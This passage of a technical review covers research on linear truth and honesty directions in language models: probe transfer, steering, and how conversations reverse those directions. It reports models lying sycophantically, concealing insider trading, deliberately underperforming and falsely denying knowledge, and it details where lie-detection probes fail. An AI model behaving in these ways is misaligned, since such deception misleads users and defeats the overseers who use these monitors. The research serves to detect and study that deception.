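They added two kinds of lying. For sycophantic lying, they first asked the model multiple-choice science questions to find out what it believed. They then asked again as a user with impressive credentials who stated a preferred answer. An answer counted as a lie if the model abandoned its original choice to agree with the user, which Llama did on 8.5% of the questions. The honest comparison used the same question and biography, but the user preferred the model's original answer.

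For expectation-inverted lying, the prompt told the model to pretend to be a dishonest person making statements about the world. Since the user then expects false statements, Ying and colleagues labelled the *true* statements as lies. They also included existing tests in which a model conceals insider trading, deliberately underperforms or lies while playing a role.

Each probe had an AUROC above 0.95 on its own domain. Probes trained on any of the five truth types worked well on the other four and on some existing deception tests, but scored only about 0.55 on sycophantic and expectation-inverted lying. A probe trained on expectation-inverted lying scored about 0.28 on the five truth types. Yet a single probe trained on all the domains did about as well on each as the best individual probe.

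The expectation-inverted result is weaker evidence against a single direction than it appears. Under those labels, "Paris is in France" is a lie, so a flawless detector of factual truth would score 0, and a detector of honesty has no obvious right answer when the user has asked for falsehoods. The combined probe has to classify the same sentence as truthful after one prompt and as a lie after another, so it must be using information about the prompt in the activation. The sycophancy result is harder to dismiss, because there the model contradicts an answer it gave without pressure.

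### Why failed transfer doesn't rule out a general direction

One direction can work in every domain even when probes trained on separate domains fail on each other. An example with two made-up domains and two-number activations shows how. In the first domain, truthful answers are at (1, 0) and untruthful ones at (-1, 0). In the second, truthful answers are at (0, 1) and untruthful ones at (0, -1).

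A probe trained on the first domain would learn the direction (1, 0). It would give every answer in the second domain a score of 0, so its AUROC there would be 0.5. A probe trained on the second domain would learn the perpendicular direction (0, 1), and its AUROC on the first domain would also be 0.5. But the direction (1, 1) gives every truthful answer a score of 1 and every untruthful answer a score of -1. A general direction therefore exists, even though training on either domain alone would not find it.

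A common direction can also exist when transfer is inverted. Suppose the truthful and untruthful answers in the second domain were at (-1, 1) and (1, -1). The first probe would rank them backwards, but the direction (1, 2) would classify both domains correctly. There is no common direction only if the separate directions cancel out.

Azizian and colleagues' results include a single direction that predicted correct answers in all seven of their question sets. That direction was the sum of seven probes, each trained on one set. It worked about as well as a probe trained on all seven sets together, which did only slightly worse on each set than the probe trained on that set alone. They read the sum's success as further evidence that the seven probes' directions are orthogonal, since overlapping probes might interfere when added.

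Neither study found a way to get the general direction without examples from every domain. When Azizian and colleagues trained on six sets and tested on the seventh, performance dropped substantially. Ying and colleagues tested their combined probe only on kinds of lie it had been trained on. They recommend training detectors on data as varied as possible, and warn that a new kind of deception could still escape detection.

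### A better measure of whether two probes agree

To explain which probes carry over to which domains, Ying and colleagues replace the usual cosine similarity with a version called the Mahalanobis cosine:

cos_Σ(w_A, w_B) = (w_Aᵀ Σ w_B) / (√(w_Aᵀ Σ w_A) × √(w_Bᵀ Σ w_B))

Here w_A and w_B are the weights of the probes from domains A and B, and the test examples come from domain B. The matrix Σ is the covariance of the test activations, which describes how much each activation value varies across the examples and how the values vary together. The numerator is the covariance of the two probes' scores on those examples, and the two square roots are the standard deviations of the scores, so the whole expression is the correlation between the two sets of scores. If every activation value varied equally and independently, it would reduce to the ordinary cosine between w_A and w_B.

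Suppose the probes are (1, 3) and (1, -3), and the test activations have a variance of 100 in the first number and 1 in the second, with no correlation between them. The ordinary cosine is (1 - 9)/10 = -0.8, which suggests that the probes point in nearly opposite directions. The Mahalanobis cosine is (100 - 9)/(100 + 9), or about 0.83. The probes' scores mostly rise and fall together on these activations because the second number, which the probes weight with opposite signs, varies much less than the first.

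Real activations are similarly lopsided. In Ying and colleagues' data, most of the variation lay along fewer than 100 of 8,192 dimensions. The Mahalanobis cosine explained 98% of the variation in how well probes transferred between domains, while the ordinary cosine explained 56%. The ordinary cosine was near zero for most pairs of domains, including definitional and empirical truth, even though the probe transferred between those two with an AUROC of 0.99. This weakens the conclusion that Azizian and colleagues drew from low cosines. In their own data, the ordinary cosine correlated only 0.59 with how well a probe transferred.

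Reading the formula as a correlation makes the 0.98 less surprising. If the probe from domain B is nearly perfect there, its scores nearly match the labels, so any probe whose scores correlate with those scores will also do well. The formula also requires both a probe and activations from domain B, so it can't predict how a detector will handle a kind of lie for which nobody has collected examples yet.

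The measure also doesn't show whether two directions would *steer* alike. The probes (1, 3) and (1, -3) rank the test examples in much the same way, but as steering vectors they push the second number in opposite directions. That number barely varied in the test data, so the data give little indication of what pushing it would do.

### Separating general from specific directions

The combined probe shows that a general direction exists, but not that domain-specific ones do too. A probe trained on one domain may mix the two kinds, so Ying and colleagues separated them with Stratified INLP (iterative nullspace projection).

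1. Train a probe on all the domains together and record its direction.
2. Remove that direction from every activation, by subtracting the activation's component along it.
3. Train a new probe on what remains, and repeat. Each new direction is perpendicular to the earlier ones.
4. After removing several directions shared by all domains, do the same for directions shared by groups of domains.
5. Train probes on each domain separately, using only what is left.

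The first general direction's accuracy ranged from 85% on logical statements to 100% on insider trading. The directions from the last step were accurate in their own domain and mostly close to chance elsewhere. The hypothesis predicts this pattern, but a quirk of one dataset would produce it too. Gemini, Google's language model, generated most of the true and false statements, and the researchers acknowledge that this may have introduced misleading patterns. Such quirks would be among the few things left once the procedure has removed everything that the domains share.

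A second test looked for directions shared by some types of truth but not all. The researchers used a method called LEACE to erase the information that lets a linear probe recognize one type of truth, then trained new probes on the other types. Each new probe still worked perfectly on the type it was trained on but failed on some of the others, depending on which type had been erased and which the probe was trained on. In a mathematical model fitted to the results, most of the truth-related information lay in directions shared by three to six types.

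The researchers also compared chat models with their base versions, the text predictors that developers turn into assistants through post-training. Probes trained on the non-ethical truth types had an AUROC of 0.74 on sycophantic lying in the base versions of both Llama-70B and Llama-8B. In the chat versions, it fell to 0.62 for Llama-70B and 0.59 for Llama-8B. Post-training thus seems to make models represent sycophantic lying less like other kinds of falsehood. In Qwen models, this shift appeared only when probe training penalized large weights more strongly, so it may depend partly on the method. Ying and colleagues suggest that the shift could explain why chat models are more sycophantic than base models, but they didn't test this by reversing the shift.

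### Steering with general and specific directions

The study's steering experiment used the smaller Llama-8B and 1,024 factual questions from a dataset called SimpleQA Verified. For each question, the researchers paired the correct answer with a wrong one of the same type, such as another person's name. They added a direction at layer 15 and measured the change in

log P(correct answer) - log P(wrong answer)

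A positive change means that the correct answer became more likely relative to the wrong one. Both effects were small. The domain-specific directions produced an average change of +0.05, which raises the odds of the correct answer over the wrong one by about 5%, and the general direction produced a change of -0.07, which lowers them by about 7%.

The effects were largest where the model already strongly favoured the correct answer, at about +0.10 for the specific directions and -0.11 for the general one. Steering did almost nothing where the model initially favoured the wrong answer. The effective specific directions mainly made the wrong answer less likely. The general direction made both answers more likely, especially the wrong one.

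Ying and colleagues conclude that general directions may be enough for monitoring, but that reliable steering seems to require specific ones. They suggest that the general direction may be a sum of specific ones, and that only the specific ones affect what the model writes. In the two-number example, a probe can safely use (1, 1) in the first domain because the second number is always 0 there. But adding (1, 1) to an activation also changes the second number, and the effects of that change can't be predicted from the probe's accuracy.

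The explanation is plausible, but the experiment supports it only weakly. The study gives no confidence intervals for the two averages and no comparison with random directions, so it isn't clear that a difference this small reflects the directions' generality. The questions also test only factual knowledge, which favours directions learned from factual statements. The specific direction for sycophancy lowered performance even more than the general one. A fair test of the hypothesis would also steer with each direction on sycophancy and the other kinds of lying, and check whether the general one does better across all of them.

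The method used to find the directions may also matter. The researchers chose logistic regression because it transferred best as a detector, but experiments by Marks and Tegmark and by Sadeghi and Becker suggest that a difference of means can steer better than a good probe. A general direction computed as a difference of means might therefore have performed better.

Ying and colleagues' experiment doesn't contradict Herbster and colleagues' results, which concerned honesty. It measured whether a model prefers correct answers to factual questions, which is closer to accuracy.

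### Lies with the same words as honest answers

Detecting deception from a model's activations is only useful if the probe picks up more than the wording. In *The Geometry of Lies*, Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues (2026) tested this on lies that have the same wording as honest replies. The reply "I do not know the answer" is a lie if the model knows the answer, but honest if it doesn't.

Their examples come from Liars' Bench, which contains 72,863 lies and honest responses from four open-weight models and defines a lie much as MASK does. In its hardest dataset, models deny knowing the answers to hazardous questions that they can answer. The benchmark's standard probe for Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct had an AUROC of 0.12 on this dataset, so it usually ranked honest responses as more deceptive than lies.

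Al Zami and colleagues compared two directions. To find the persona direction, they had the model answer the same questions as deceptive characters, such as a spin doctor, and as honest ones, such as a whistleblower. The direction is the difference of means between the two groups. Mahadik and Skapars had proposed this method with 8 deceptive and 7 honest roles. Al Zami and colleagues added ten more roles, including characters who pretend not to know things and characters who really don't know them.

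The knowledge direction was built without deceptive role-play, from 60 questions that the model can answer and 60 that nobody can, such as questions about unrecorded private details of real places. The same scripted denial of knowledge followed every question. The direction is the difference of means, pointing from the unanswerable questions to the answerable ones. Since the replies were identical, the direction can't depend on their wording.

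On Llama, the wider persona direction had an average AUROC of 0.916 across six datasets, against 0.732 for probes trained on one dataset and tested on the others. It scored 0.912 on the hazardous questions, but checking whether the reply denied knowledge, without looking at any activations, scored 0.916 on the same data, because 125 of the 139 lies were denials and most of the honest answers weren't.

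The researchers therefore compared only replies with the same words. They also scored 1,000 random directions to find the range of scores expected by chance. The table shows the AUROC of the best persona direction and of the knowledge direction, along with the upper end of the range containing the middle 95% of the random directions' scores.

| Model | Best persona direction | Knowledge direction | Upper end of random range |
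|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.721 | 0.793 | 0.733 |
| Mistral-Small-3.1-24B | 0.784 | 0.840 | 0.755 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.550 | 0.602 | 0.584 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.624 | 0.585 | 0.622 |

Much of the persona direction's success on these lies thus came from the wording of the replies. The knowledge direction was clearly better than chance on Llama and Mistral, and narrowly better on Qwen. It failed on Gemma, but the researchers had only 34 lies for that model and could match only the opening sentence.

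This is evidence that lying about knowledge can produce a signal that a direction for deceptive characters misses. However, the lies and the honest denials answer different questions, so the knowledge direction may partly detect the kind of question. On Llama, an ordinary probe trained on instructed lies did about as well as the knowledge direction on the same replies (AUROC 0.779; difference 0.014, 95% interval -0.018 to 0.044), so a separate knowledge direction may not be necessary on that model.

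The persona direction also failed on Qwen, where its average AUROC across datasets was 0.453, below the single-dataset probes' 0.559. Qwen had stayed fully in character in only 28% of its role-play answers, so Al Zami and colleagues changed the prompts. That raised the figure to 69%, but the average AUROC rose only to 0.469. Most of the shortfall came from the hazardous questions, and the researchers don't know why the direction reverses on them. So a method that produces a broadly useful direction in one model may not do so in another.

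Adding the scores of the two directions didn't settle whether a model needs both. The sum, which is itself a single direction, averaged 0.922 on Llama, not a clear improvement on 0.916. It raised the average on Mistral and Qwen and lowered it on Gemma.

### Steering with persona and knowledge directions

Al Zami and colleagues also steered Llama in 27 role-play scenarios, each of which gave the model an unfavourable fact and a reason to hide it. They added or subtracted each direction at the middle layer, scaled to 30% of the activation's length. An AI assistant scored each answer without being told which direction had produced it, giving 1 if the answer disclosed the fact, 0.5 if it partly did and 0 if it didn't. The average score without steering was 0.48. The table shows the averages with steering and the 95% interval for each change.

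| Direction | Towards deception | Towards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Wider persona direction | 0.20 (change -0.41 to -0.13) | 0.61 (change 0.00 to +0.26) |
| Original persona direction | 0.20 (change -0.41 to -0.15) | 0.57 (change -0.06 to +0.24) |
| Probe trained on instructed lies | 0.39 (change -0.22 to +0.04) | 0.50 (change -0.11 to +0.15) |
| First random direction | 0.48 (change -0.09 to +0.09) | 0.43 (change -0.17 to +0.04) |
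| Second random direction | 0.52 (change -0.11 to +0.19) | 0.46 (change -0.09 to +0.06) |

Both persona directions made the model conceal more, but the random directions did not. Steering towards honesty had a smaller effect, and neither interval lies entirely above zero. The ten extra roles made no difference to concealment, although they had greatly improved detection on the hazardous questions. The steered answers also imitated the deceptive characters' manner, so the vector may work by making the model play a character. The test used one answer per scenario and one steering strength, which is too small to show whether the direction would work in other settings.

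Two smaller runs used the knowledge direction. In one, subtracting it made Llama deny knowing the answers to hazardous questions, even though it still gave those answers when the researchers checked. Denials rose from 5% to 70%, while random directions of the same size raised them by at most 10 percentage points. Adding the direction had no useful effect. Steering also didn't change the responses to general-knowledge questions, even though the direction came from questions of that kind. Most responses were graded by pattern matching, and the researchers call these runs only suggestive.

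## The case that the conversation changes what a direction means

A third position holds that a direction's meaning depends on the conversation, so a direction that points from false to true at the start of a chat may point from true to false by the end. If each direction kept its meaning, even a model with several truth directions would be fairly easy to steer, because an engineer could look up the right vector for each kind of lie.

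The main evidence comes from *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (Lampinen, Li and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026), which tracked a factuality direction in Gemma 3 27B, an open-weight model from Google. After some conversations, wrong answers about the topic under discussion scored higher along this direction than right ones. After one of these conversations, steering along the direction also had the opposite of its usual effect.

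### Measuring factuality as a conversation goes on

The researchers had a language model write yes/no questions and then rewrite each one to reverse the correct answer. They filtered the results by hand. "Yes" and "no" were correct equally often, so a direction that only separated the two words would do no better than guessing.

Some questions were generic, such as whether sound can travel through the vacuum of space or whether the model is a large language model. Others concerned the topic of a particular conversation, such as "Do you experience qualia?" (Qualia are subjective experiences, like what it is like to see red.)

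For each question, the researchers showed the model each answer, "Yes" and "No", as if it had just given it, and recorded the model's activation at that word. They found the factuality direction by training a logistic regression on 90% of the generic questions to tell correct answers from incorrect ones. Because the researchers supplied the answers, they could see how the model represents an answer it would never give on its own.

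They summarized the results with a margin score:

margin = Σ [φ(qᵢ, aᵢ⁺) − φ(qᵢ, aᵢ⁻)]

Here φ is the score the regression assigns to an answer, aᵢ⁺ is the correct answer to question qᵢ, and aᵢ⁻ is the incorrect one. If the correct answer to a question scores 3 and the incorrect one scores −2, the question adds 5 to the margin. If those scores are −1 and 2 after a conversation, it adds −3. A negative margin means that, on the whole, the direction scores incorrect answers higher than correct ones.

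Lowering both scores by the same amount doesn't change the margin. A misplaced boundary, like the one that hurt Llama's exam scores under target steering, therefore can't cause a negative margin, and recalibrating the boundary can't fix one.

### Opposite day

The simplest test used a prompt of three short exchanges. The user says that today is opposite day and asks for the opposite of every real answer. The model's scripted replies are written to follow this rule, claiming for example that all the Fortune 500 companies are based in Antarctica.

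With no prompt, the factuality direction cleanly separated right and wrong answers to science questions that Lampinen and colleagues had held out of training. The separation shrank after the first exchange and reversed over the next two. A direction for ethics, found in the same way, also reversed. They saw both reversals in Qwen3-14B too, with more noise.

This doesn't yet show that the model's representation of truth changed. Post-training rewards factual answers, so in ordinary data the true answer is nearly always the one the model is expected to give. A probe trained on such data may learn to recognize the expected answer, and opposite day reverses which answer is expected.

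To reduce this problem, the researchers added opposite-day versions of the generic questions to the training data, labelled by what is actually true, and refitted the direction. They also chose the layer partly by how well the direction classified generic questions after the conversations they were about to test. Both choices made the new direction more likely to keep its meaning.

### The consciousness and chakras conversations

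They then tested the refitted direction on two longer conversations. One was part of a chat about machine consciousness that Shanahan and Singler published in 2024. The other was a role-play in which the model describes the spiritual power of chakras (energy centres in the body, according to some Indian traditions) and ends up calling itself a god. Gemma had produced neither conversation, but the researchers replayed the text as though it had.

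In both cases, the margin for generic questions stayed roughly the same, while the margin for questions about the conversation's topic went from positive to negative. The model's own answers changed in a similar way. The table shows the percentage of answers that were correct.

| Questions | No conversation | After opposite day | After consciousness | After chakras |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0 | 11.8 | 95.0 | 95.0 |
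| The model's identity | 90.0 | 26.7 | 86.7 | 63.3 |
| Consciousness | 86.4 | 45.5 | 36.4 | not reported |
| Chakras | 77.8 | not reported | not reported | 0 |

After the chakras conversation, Gemma got every chakra question wrong but still answered 95% of the general ones correctly, so the long prompt hadn't simply confused it. The chakras result is also easier to interpret than the consciousness result, because people disagree about whether a language model could be conscious, and some of the "correct" answers in the consciousness set are therefore open to dispute. The researchers chose the more extreme chakras role-play partly to avoid this ambiguity.

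The reversals appeared about a third of the way through the model, as soon as a probe could read factuality reliably, and persisted through the later layers. A badly chosen layer therefore does not explain them either, though it may explain some of the failures that Poulis and colleagues found with negated statements.

The same effects appeared with another extraction method, Contrast-Consistent Search, which finds a truth direction without labels by looking for one that gives a statement and its negation opposite scores. The researchers ran it 100 times and kept the 70 runs that worked well on generic questions. After the conversations, these directions often scored at or below chance on the topic questions, and often below chance on the generic ones.

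### Which conversations cause a reversal

Replaying someone else's words might be an artificial way to change a model, so Lampinen and colleagues repeated the consciousness conversation with Gemma writing its own replies. They kept the user's messages as close to the original as those replies allowed. The topic questions reversed in much the same way.

In another script, two copies of a language model argue about whether they are conscious. After a few turns, the factuality scores swung back and forth depending on which side Gemma was playing.

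The researchers also added one exchange to the end of the chakras conversation. The user tells the model that it has been under evaluation and asks it to report any problems with its responses, and the scripted reply criticizes those responses. The margin for chakra questions moved substantially back towards the correct answers but didn't become positive again. Unexpectedly, the margin for generic questions shrank, even though Gemma still answered 94.8% of them correctly. The direction therefore can't simply measure how often the model answers correctly.

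Stories had much less effect than the conversations did. When the user asked for a science fiction story and the model supplied one about a civilization inside the sun, the margins barely moved. A story about a conscious language model with Gemma's name moved them somewhat more. So reading false claims isn't enough to reverse the direction. It seems to matter that the model has apparently been making the claims in its own voice.

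The smaller 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3 showed similar but weaker reversals, and the 4-billion-parameter version showed little reliable change, perhaps because it makes less use of context. Attempts to repeat the longer conversations on Qwen3-14B failed because the model got only 52.2% of the consciousness questions right before any conversation, which left no reliable baseline for measuring change.

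Every conversation needs its own set of questions, so the researchers tested only a few conversations. All the reversals for the longer conversations come from Gemma 3 and from scripts about unusual subjects.

### Steering before and after the conversation

None of this shows what steering would do, because the probe read activations at an answer already in the text, and changing those activations can't change the answer. Lampinen and colleagues therefore ran a separate steering experiment with a different direction, which they report in an appendix.

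The researchers trained regressions on activations from the token just before the answer, to predict whether the answer was "Yes" or "No". The training examples were again generic questions, with and without the opposite-day prompt. They then steered Gemma along the resulting direction before it answered and measured how its tendency to say "yes" changed.

| Questions | Steering with no conversation | Steering after the full conversation |
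|---|---|---|
| Consciousness | More "yes" | More "yes" |
| Chakras | More "yes" | More "no" |

This is the most direct evidence against a direction that works everywhere, because one conversation reversed the effect even though the model, the questions and the direction were the same. An engineer who had tested the vector only on the consciousness conversation would have wrongly concluded that long contexts were safe.

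The experiment is seriously limited as evidence about honesty, however, because the direction pushes the model towards "yes", which is wrong for half of the questions. Even when the push worked as intended, it wouldn't make the model more truthful. The reversal also occurred in a single conversation. To refute a fixed direction, it would have to persist at other steering strengths, but the appendix reports neither a sweep over strengths nor a comparison with random directions. The researchers also point out that activations before and after an answer play different roles. The steering result therefore doesn't establish that the factuality direction from the earlier tests affects behaviour at all.

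The reversal could have happened without any change in what the direction represents. Suppose the direction represents "the true answer is yes", which a probe trained partly on opposite-day examples might learn. After the chakras conversation, Gemma was giving the opposite of the true answer every time, so pushing it towards "the true answer is yes" would make it say "no" more often. After the consciousness conversation, its answers were a mixture of right and wrong, so a full reversal would be less likely. Nobody has tested this explanation. If it is right, the later layers are using the same signal differently, and a fixed push would still have the opposite of its intended effect.

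Herbster and colleagues' honesty vector kept working over five turns, but those conversations were about admitting a failure, and no one led the model to adopt a new set of claims about the world. Herbster and colleagues also steered the prompt tokens. Doing the same throughout the chakras conversation might have weakened the role before Gemma reached the question.

### Context should move statements, but how far?

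A statement's position along a truth direction should depend partly on context. For example, "The children are wet" becomes more likely to be true after "Four children are playing in some water". Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (*Truth-value judgment in language models*, 2024) measured this in four models of 7 and 13 billion parameters by placing premises before a hypothesis and recording how a truth probe's output changed.

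One probe, trained on Llama-2-7B using school science questions without any premises, gave hypotheses an average probability of being true of 0.50 when they stood alone, 0.78 after premises that supported them and 0.24 after premises that contradicted them. A direction learned without context thus responded sensibly to context. But random characters or unrelated premises moved the probability about as much as the real premises did. Training the probe on examples with premises roughly halved this error.

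Schouten and colleagues also steered the premise rather than the hypothesis. In Llama-2-13B, they pushed the tokens that mark a premise as correct backwards along the truth direction, then used the same direction to measure the probability that the hypothesis was true. That probability fell by at most about ten percentage points for hypotheses that followed from the premise, and rose for those that contradicted it. This supports the one-direction side, since steering one statement along a direction had the expected effect on another statement, measured along the same direction. However, the experiment measured a probe reading, not the model's written output.

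The same experiments suggest why chat models might be especially susceptible to the effects that Lampinen and colleagues found. In the later layers of OLMo-7B, the version trained to follow instructions was more sensitive than the base version to whether the text had affirmed or denied a premise. Instruction tuning may make a model more likely to represent earlier assertions as true, even when they conflict with its own assessment.

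### Measuring how far the direction turns

Probes can show that a direction has stopped working without showing where the new one lies. Adarsh, Maistro and Lioma (2026), in *How Context Shapes Truth*, measured the change directly in four models of 3 to 12 billion parameters. They instructed a model to support or refute a statement, recorded its activation just before it responded, and subtracted the activation for the false response from the one for the true response. Doing this with and without a relevant passage gives two truth vectors for each statement, v_c and v_nc. The angle between them is

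θ = arccos( v_c · v_nc / (‖v_c‖ ‖v_nc‖) )

In the early layers, θ was close to 90 degrees. It fell sharply to a minimum around layer 15 in Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-Nemo-12B, and between layers 20 and 25 in the two smaller models. It then levelled off or rose again, depending on the dataset. The truth vectors are therefore most closely aligned in the middle layers, where most researchers steer, but they never point in exactly the same direction.

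Passages that contradicted what the model had learned in training turned the vector more than passages that agreed with it. In the last layer of Llama, contradictory passages turned the vector 13 to 22 degrees further than random or unrelated text did. Passages that agreed with the model's knowledge showed no such increase, and they turned the vector less than some kinds of random text did.

These angles probably overstate how far a general truth direction moves, because the study compares vectors for single statements and then averages the angles. Suppose each vector is the sum of a shared truth component and a prompt-specific component, which are perpendicular and both of length 1. If the context replaces only the prompt-specific component with another of the same length, perpendicular to both, the cosine between the old and new vectors is 1/2 and the angle is 60 degrees, although the shared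 direction hasn't moved. The unadjusted angles don't correct for this, but comparing relevant text with random text partly does.

Context also changed the length of the vectors. In the last layer, vectors with context were 0.85 to 1.34 times as long as those without it, and they were longer in 22 of the 32 combinations of model and dataset. If this carries over to steering, a fixed strength would cover a larger share of the gap between true and false in some contexts than in others. That would be evidence against a fixed vector but not a fixed direction. However, Adarsh and colleagues didn't steer the models, and neither the angle nor the length consistently predicted how context changed the models' output probabilities.

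### Where the lie is and what the instructions are

Some apparent changes of meaning come from reading the wrong token. In *Exploring the generalization of LLM truth directions on conversational formats*, Ichmoukhamedov and Martens (2025) trained probes on two 8-billion-parameter models. Probes trained on plain statements worked well on short conversations that ended with a lie, but poorly when small talk followed the same lie.

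The researchers then ended every conversation with a fixed phrase asking the model to assess it for truth and lies. This greatly improved accuracy on the longer conversations. A control phrase, which asked the model to count letters, also helped, but less, so part of the benefit came from making all the prompts end in the same way. This failure is less worrying than a reversal because the information was recoverable, but it means that a truth direction found at one position in a conversation may not be usable at another. The study also centred the activations separately for each format and topic, which a detector facing a single new conversation couldn't do.

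Instructions to deceive are another kind of context. *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?* (Long, Fu and colleagues, 2025) tests how models judge statements under a truthful, a neutral or a deceptive prompt. Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on simple affirmative statements fell from 97% under the neutral prompt to 10% under the deceptive one. Mistral-7B barely followed the deceptive prompt, and its accuracy stayed at 92%.

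In Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B, linear probes could predict the model's "True" or "False" output under all three prompts. Long and colleagues infer that the factual signal persists and that later layers change only the output word. The probes don't establish this, because they predict the answer the model was told to give, and the researchers trained separate probes for each prompt. The results therefore don't show whether one direction would work for all three prompts or each would need its own.

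The study also used sparse autoencoders, which break an activation down into many features, only a few of which are active at once. On statements about cities, the truthful and neutral prompts activated similar features in Llama, while the deceptive prompt produced a sharp change around layers 10 to 15. So an instruction to lie changes much more than one signal in the activation, and a steering vector applied after those layers is added to a different activation than it would be under the other two prompts.

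### Role-play or a change of belief?

Lampinen and colleagues think Gemma's representations reorganize to fit the role it is playing; they don't claim that it came to believe in chakras. That would explain why the scores swung back and forth during the argument, why one self-critical reply undid much of the change, and why stories had little effect. Anthropic's research on what it calls the Assistant Axis makes this plausible. In three models, the direction that accounted for most of the difference between characters measured how much a character resembled the usual assistant. A conversation that turns the assistant into a god could plausibly move the model far along that direction.

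Other evidence suggests that role-play leaves a model's representation of truth mostly intact. Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, had Llama-3.3-70B play 15 characters from the past, including Darwin. They scored false statements the character would have believed, such as the claim that light travels through an ether, and compared them with false statements on similar topics the character would have rejected.

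Prompting alone made the model adopt the character's identity every time, but its truth scores changed little. For all 15 characters, the scores of falsehoods the character would have believed rose relative to those of other falsehoods. Fine-tuning on in-character answers moved these falsehoods only 5% of the way from the average score for false statements to the average for true ones. In a model with emergent misalignment, falsehoods about historical atrocities moved 28% of the way.

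That misaligned model is also relevant to Herbster and colleagues' claim that fine-tuning did not rotate their honesty direction. Sturgeon and colleagues trained truth probes before and after the model's fine-tuning, and the cosine similarity between them was about 0.58, an angle of roughly 55 degrees. Truth and honesty may behave differently, and two probes can differ for reasons unrelated to fine-tuning, but the result makes it harder to assume that fine-tuning leaves such directions unchanged.

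The two role-play studies may disagree because they used different probes. Lampinen and colleagues included opposite-day examples to stop their direction from tracking the expected answer, but a probe can confuse truth with other things too. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) checked for other confusions by testing eight existing probes for truth or deception on 8,916 answers from three models, including Gemma 3 27B. Half the answers came from the ordinary assistant and half from characters such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician.

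Many of the probes failed, particularly when the true and the false answer both followed the same character's prompt, which is the comparison closest to Lampinen and colleagues' own. Three further tests suggested why. In one, the model has to add 7 and 6 and put the answer in square brackets. The correct answer appears in round brackets and the wrong answer in square ones, so a probe that tracks whether an answer follows instructions picks the wrong one. The second test sets truth against the likelier answer, and the third sets it against a belief that the prompt attributes to the character. Each of the eight probes failed at least one of the three tests.

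Von Klinski and colleagues then trained a new linear probe on elementary facts and on answers that conflict with an instruction. It passed all three tests and, overall, separated true from false answers under role-play better than any of the earlier probes. So there seems to be a direction that keeps tracking truth while the model plays a character, and the reversal in Gemma may partly reflect which direction Lampinen and colleagues extracted. But the characters came from short system prompts followed by a single question, so the new probe has not been tested on anything like the chakras conversation.

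Even if the role-play explanation is right, steering might not make Gemma answer truthfully. Gemma may still have represented the correct answers about chakras somewhere while giving none of them. But adding a vector along a direction that tracks truth would help only if the later layers, in that role, still used the direction to choose the answer. One could test this by steering Gemma with the new probe's direction after the chakras conversation and checking whether the accuracy of its answers rose from zero.

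## When one direction can work although contexts differ

In Gemma, the chakras conversation reversed the effect of steering. In other models, adding a relevant passage to the context rotated the truth vectors by up to about 90 degrees. These changes have very different consequences for steering, because one vector can work in two contexts whose best directions are 90 degrees apart but not in two whose best directions are opposite.

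The derivation below makes this precise. It is original to this report but relies on a theorem Paul Gordan proved in 1873.

### A test for a common direction

Let b be a score for the behaviour, such as the logarithm of the odds that the model gives the honest answer rather than the dishonest one. The score depends on the activation h at the steered layer. Its gradient, g, is a vector listing how fast b rises as each number in h increases. For a small push,

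b(h + αv) − b(h) ≈ α (v · g)

With a positive α, the vector makes the model more honest where v · g is positive and less honest where it is negative. The context matters because g depends on the initial activation and on the earlier text that the later layers use.

Suppose an engineer cares about n contexts, with gradients g₁ to gₙ. One direction v works in all of them if every product v · gᵢ is positive. Such a direction exists unless some weighted average of the gradients, with non-negative weights that add up to 1, is zero.

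If a weighted average of the gradients is zero, then for any v the same weighted average of the products v · gᵢ is also zero, so the products can't all be positive. Conversely, suppose no weighted average is zero. The weighted averages fill a shape whose corners are gradients, and the origin lies outside it. Let v be the point of the shape closest to the origin. Every gradient then has a positive product with v, because otherwise moving from v towards that gradient would lead to a point of the shape even closer to the origin.

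Testing contexts in pairs can miss a conflict, because each pair can have a direction that works even when no direction works in all the contexts. For example, suppose activations have two numbers and the gradients in three contexts are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−1, −1). The direction (1, 1) works in the first two contexts, (1, −2) in the first and third, and (−2, 1) in the second and third. But no direction works in all three, because the gradients add up to zero.

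Exact conflicts should be rare in real models. They require a weighted average of the contexts' gradients to be zero, which is possible only if the gradients are linearly dependent. A hundred arbitrary vectors in a space of 8,192 dimensions almost never are, so a common direction nearly always exists for a short list of contexts. However, its effect may be too weak to be useful, and it may not work in contexts outside the list.

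### What a common direction costs

Steering along a context's own gradient changes the score most for a given length of push. Any other direction achieves that change multiplied by its cosine similarity with the gradient. If two gradients have the same length and an angle θ between them, the best compromise is the line midway between them. Its cosine similarity with each is

cos(θ/2) = √((1 + cos θ) / 2)

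| Cosine between the two gradients | Cosine of the midline with each | Length of push needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.87 | 1.15 |
| 0 | 0.71 | 1.41 |
| −0.5 | 0.50 | 2 |
| −0.98 | 0.10 | 10 |
| −1 | No midline | Impossible |

The last column compares the push needed along the midline with the push needed along each context's own gradient. When the gradients are at right angles, the midline requires only 41% more push. This extra push grows without bound as the gradients approach opposite directions.

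Adding contexts can also require a longer push. If the gradients for n contexts are equally long and perpendicular to each other, the best common direction has a cosine of 1/√n with each. For 25 contexts the cosine is 0.2, so the push must be five times as long as one along a single context's gradient to have the same effect there.

Longer pushes make text less coherent, so a common direction can exist and still be useless if it requires too long a push. With 25 perpendicular gradients, an engineer might well prefer choosing among 25 short vectors to adding one long vector everywhere, even though a common direction exists.

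### Where the approximation fails

The formula holds only for small pushes. The gradient changes as the activation moves, so a push that raises the score at first can end up lowering it, as happened with Luikham's fabrication vector. For pushes as long as those in Herbster and colleagues' target steering, the gradient at the starting point poorly predicts the push's effect. If the activations lie along a curve, the best direction also changes along the curve, which is why some methods recompute it.

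The studies also don't steer with gradients. A difference of means measures how honest and dishonest activations differ on average, whereas a gradient measures how the score changes when an activation is changed slightly, and the two can point in quite different directions. A gradient isn't necessarily a better steering vector, because it describes a single activation and may point towards activations that no ordinary text produces.

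If a difference-of-means vector v pushes the model the wrong way in some context, v · g is negative there, but another vector might still work in every context. The angle between truth vectors extracted in two contexts also isn't the angle between the two gradients, so we can't use the large angles that Adarsh and colleagues measured to work out how much longer a shared steering vector would have to be.

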